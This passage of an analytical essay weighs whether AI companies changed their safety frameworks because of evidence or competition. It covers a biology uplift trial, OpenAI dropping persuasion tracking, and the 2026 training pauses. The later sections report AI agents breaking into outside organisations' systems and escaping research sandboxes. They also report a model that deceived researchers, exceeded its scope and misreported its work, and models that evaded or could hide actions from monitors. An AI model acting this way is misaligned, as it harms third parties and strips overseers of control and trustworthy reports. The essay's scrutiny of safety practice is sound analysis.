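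2. **The change is confined to the risk that the evidence concerns.** A study of biology gives no reason to shorten tests for hacking. If the company cut both, it probably wanted to save time or money.
3. **People without a commercial stake read the evidence the same way.** If university biologists think the study is too small to show much, the company may have had another reason to find it convincing.
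4. **Bad news tightens practice as readily as good news loosens it.** Suppose the study halves the managers' estimate of the danger, and they cut the review from 20 days to 10. If a later study doubles the estimate again, they should go back to 20. If they go back only to 12, the evidence does not explain the missing 8 days.

Competition may have contributed even to a change that passes all four tests, because with more time the company might have kept a review it thought nearly useless. Failing a test counts against the evidence explanation but does not show that competition was the cause, because a company short of money could make a change that fails the same test.

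### The biology trial

The best public evidence on biological risk comes from a randomized trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that used harmless materials. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

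The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, so the result was better news than they had expected.

It was weak good news, though, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Suppose an analyst thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time. If AI had no effect, it would find no significant benefit at least 95% of the time. After such a result, the analyst's belief in a doubling should be:

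0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The AI group's slightly lower success rate would reduce this somewhat further, but a fall from 50% to 40% or slightly below is a poor reason to drop a safeguard.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A company could still quote the 5.2% to justify relaxing its safeguards, and critics could use the 1.4 from the same trial to argue against it.

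### Biological tests that show neither low nor high risk

Anthropic describes its evidence as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which did not resolve the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic does not name the trial. It may not be the one by Hong and colleagues, because six days after the date on their paper, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the results of a large randomized trial were still to come.

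Anthropic made two changes that this evidence might explain. The first was to tighten its precautions in May 2025 by activating its ASL-3 safeguards, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. That decision does well on the tests because the worrying results came first and the safeguards mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons. They also included security for model weights, which protects against more than biological misuse. The later trial results gave outsiders no strong reason to call the precaution unnecessary.

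The second change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. It attributed the decision partly to this ambiguity and partly to politics and the difficulty of acting alone. The evidence explains this change less well than the first. The pledge covered every danger in the policy, including the automation of AI research, so uncertainty about biology cannot fully account for dropping it. Hong and colleagues' results also appeared about a year after Karnofsky began pushing for the change.

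However, Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were harder to measure against than it expected, and it did not claim that biological risk had turned out to be small. That finding could justify rewriting a threshold without justifying weaker protection.

Hong and colleagues conclude that AI gave novices a modest benefit, and they warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry association, helped pay for the study and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

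Neither company appears to have used the trial to justify relaxing its biological safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI still classed its new GPT-6.2 models as "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A trial of mid-2025 models would have been weak evidence for relaxing safeguards on models released more than a year later.

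### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Persuasion was the risk that a model could change what people believe or do. OpenAI dropped this category in April 2025, when it released a new version of the framework (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

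OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria for tracking a risk. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify which of these criteria persuasion failed. It said it would address persuasion through other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse.

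The decision does poorly as a response to new evidence:

- **Order.** OpenAI cited no finding that AI persuasion had become less dangerous. It mentioned its studies of persuasion and its reports on influence operations as continuing work, so there is no date to compare with the decision.
- **Scope.** The same revision moved nuclear and radiological risks, and parts of the old autonomy category, to a less closely monitored research list. It also gave AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own. OpenAI was reorganizing the whole framework, and persuasion did not make even the research list.
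- **Outside opinion.** In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. But the dispute is largely about what the framework should cover, and a persuasion experiment could not settle that.
- **Bad news.** OpenAI says it will review its categories when it learns significant new information, so persuasion could return. But strong evidence of gradual harm to public debate might not be enough, because the harm would have to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

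OpenAI most likely changed its view of what the framework was for, rather than of how persuasive its models were. That weakens the explanation that new evidence about risk drove the change, but it doesn't give competition much support either. The update came right before the release of o3, so dropping a category could have saved time on a launch that OpenAI's critics already considered rushed. But OpenAI gave a practical reason for moving nuclear risk, saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

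According to a footnote in the framework, OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's safety framework, which had come out two months earlier. This suggests another influence, since a company can borrow a definition from a rival without feeling any pressure to move faster. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how long the persuasion tests took and whether OpenAI expected o3 or a later model to reach a level that would delay its release.

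### The pauses of 2026

Evidence of danger from AI agents in 2026 provides a better case for the fourth test. Both leading American companies slowed some of their work after it emerged. If competition had made them ignore the evidence, we would expect them to have carried on as before.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites two signs of growing risk, the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security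 efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause covered the training of OpenAI's most capable models and ended on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and other weaknesses that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and restricted internet access before resuming training.

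Late that month, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the news, so it was holding back its best new model while releasing others quickly.

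These decisions are good evidence that bad news can still change what companies do in a close race. They are weaker evidence that the companies respond evenly to good and bad news. The break-ins were hard to ignore because they affected outsiders, who could complain, sue or go to the press. A worrying result that only the company knew about would be a stricter test. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to that because OpenAI found them in its own testing. But business customers would soon have noticed that the model exceeded its permissions and misreported its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back.

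### Why the pauses do not rule out competition

The counterfactual is still missing. Suppose that OpenAI, with no rivals, would have stopped training for 40 days in September:

- actual pause: 11 days
- pause without rivals (invented): 40 days
- effect of competition: 11 − 40 = −29 days

Competition would then have shortened the pause by almost three-quarters, even though OpenAI visibly responded to the evidence. If OpenAI would have needed only 11 days even without competition, competition had no effect on the pause's length. Nobody outside the company knows which case is closer to the truth. The best record would be a list of conditions for restarting, written when the pause began, which a researcher could compare with what OpenAI had finished by October 1.

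Competition could also have contributed to the incidents. A company in a hurry might give agents internet access before securing its test environments, then respond sincerely when the agents escape. A study that began with the break-ins would count the response but miss the earlier cut in security work.

Slowing down in August probably also put each company at less of a competitive disadvantage than usual, because its main rival had just had a similar incident and was pausing some work at about the same time. A pause by one company while the others accelerated would better test whether new evidence about risk can outweigh competitive pressure.

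### What has happened since October

OpenAI soon resumed releases, launching GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also reached the Critical cyber threshold, in late October. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI kept the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra and said Terra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and report problems honestly. GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in those areas, so OpenAI may have been applying the same standard to both models.

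The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also said it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

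On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. The timing fits a competitive motive but is weak evidence for one, because OpenAI had been without a new top model since early September.

The evidence from GPT-6.2's safeguards is mixed. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cybersecurity requests and admitted that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, which is a commercial cost. But the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written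 reasoning.

The first of these faults resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. Researchers could find out by running both models through the same tests. If GPT-6.2 did no better on the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, then OpenAI lowered its standard within two months and would need new evidence to justify that.

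Anthropic's slowdown, announced on November 30, is harder to use for the fourth test because Amodei says it was not a response to any specific piece of bad news.

### When competition shapes the evidence

The hardest case for an analyst is when a company sincerely believes the danger is low, but believes it because competition affected how it looked for danger.

Suppose a model may have a dangerous capability, and the invented company's testers have a 25% chance of finding it in each week of testing if it is there. In eight weeks they would find it with a probability of about 90% (1 − 0.75⁸). In one week the probability is only 25%. The managers start with a 50% belief that the capability exists, and the testers find nothing. The managers' belief should then be:

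- after eight weeks: 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 1) ≈ 9%
- after one week: 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 1) ≈ 43%

A company can truthfully say that its tests found no dangerous capability whether it tested for eight weeks or for one. If a rival's launch made it cut testing from eight weeks to one, and it then relaxed a safeguard because the tests found nothing, competition caused the relaxation by weakening the evidence.

This decision could pass all four tests. The result came before the change and concerned only the relevant capability. Outsiders who knew only that the tests were clean might agree with the managers, and the managers might have tightened the safeguard if the testers had found a problem. The evidence is a mediator here, like growth caused by competition. The analyst has to ask who chose the length and type of testing, and whether they would have chosen differently without the rival.

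Competition can also influence how staff interpret existing test results. Its influence is likely to be greatest when tests don't show whether the risk is low or high, because the decision then depends on whether the company adds safeguards unless risk is shown to be low, or only if it is shown to be high. Anthropic activated its stricter biological safeguards in 2025 because it could not show that the risk was low. A company that required proof of high risk could have left its safeguards unchanged after the same results. Pressure from rivals could move a company from the first rule to the second without any change in the evidence.

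The pressure that Karnofsky described under Anthropic's old pledge is an example, since pausing alone would have put the company at a disadvantage against its rivals. He felt this pressure in judgments about thresholds and about whether safeguards were on track. He expects honest risk reporting to be easier now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a pause.

If he is right, dropping the pledge weakened a promise but improved how evidence about risk was interpreted. Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research fits that prediction, although faster progress in AI would also explain the statement.

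Researchers can protect their conclusions from this kind of pressure by setting the rules in advance and hiding the results from the people who apply those rules. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before their trial began. After it ended, they lowered the standard for successful virus production because the materials they had supplied made the original too demanding. They did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favor either answer. By contrast, a company that changes a danger threshold usually already knows how its model scored.
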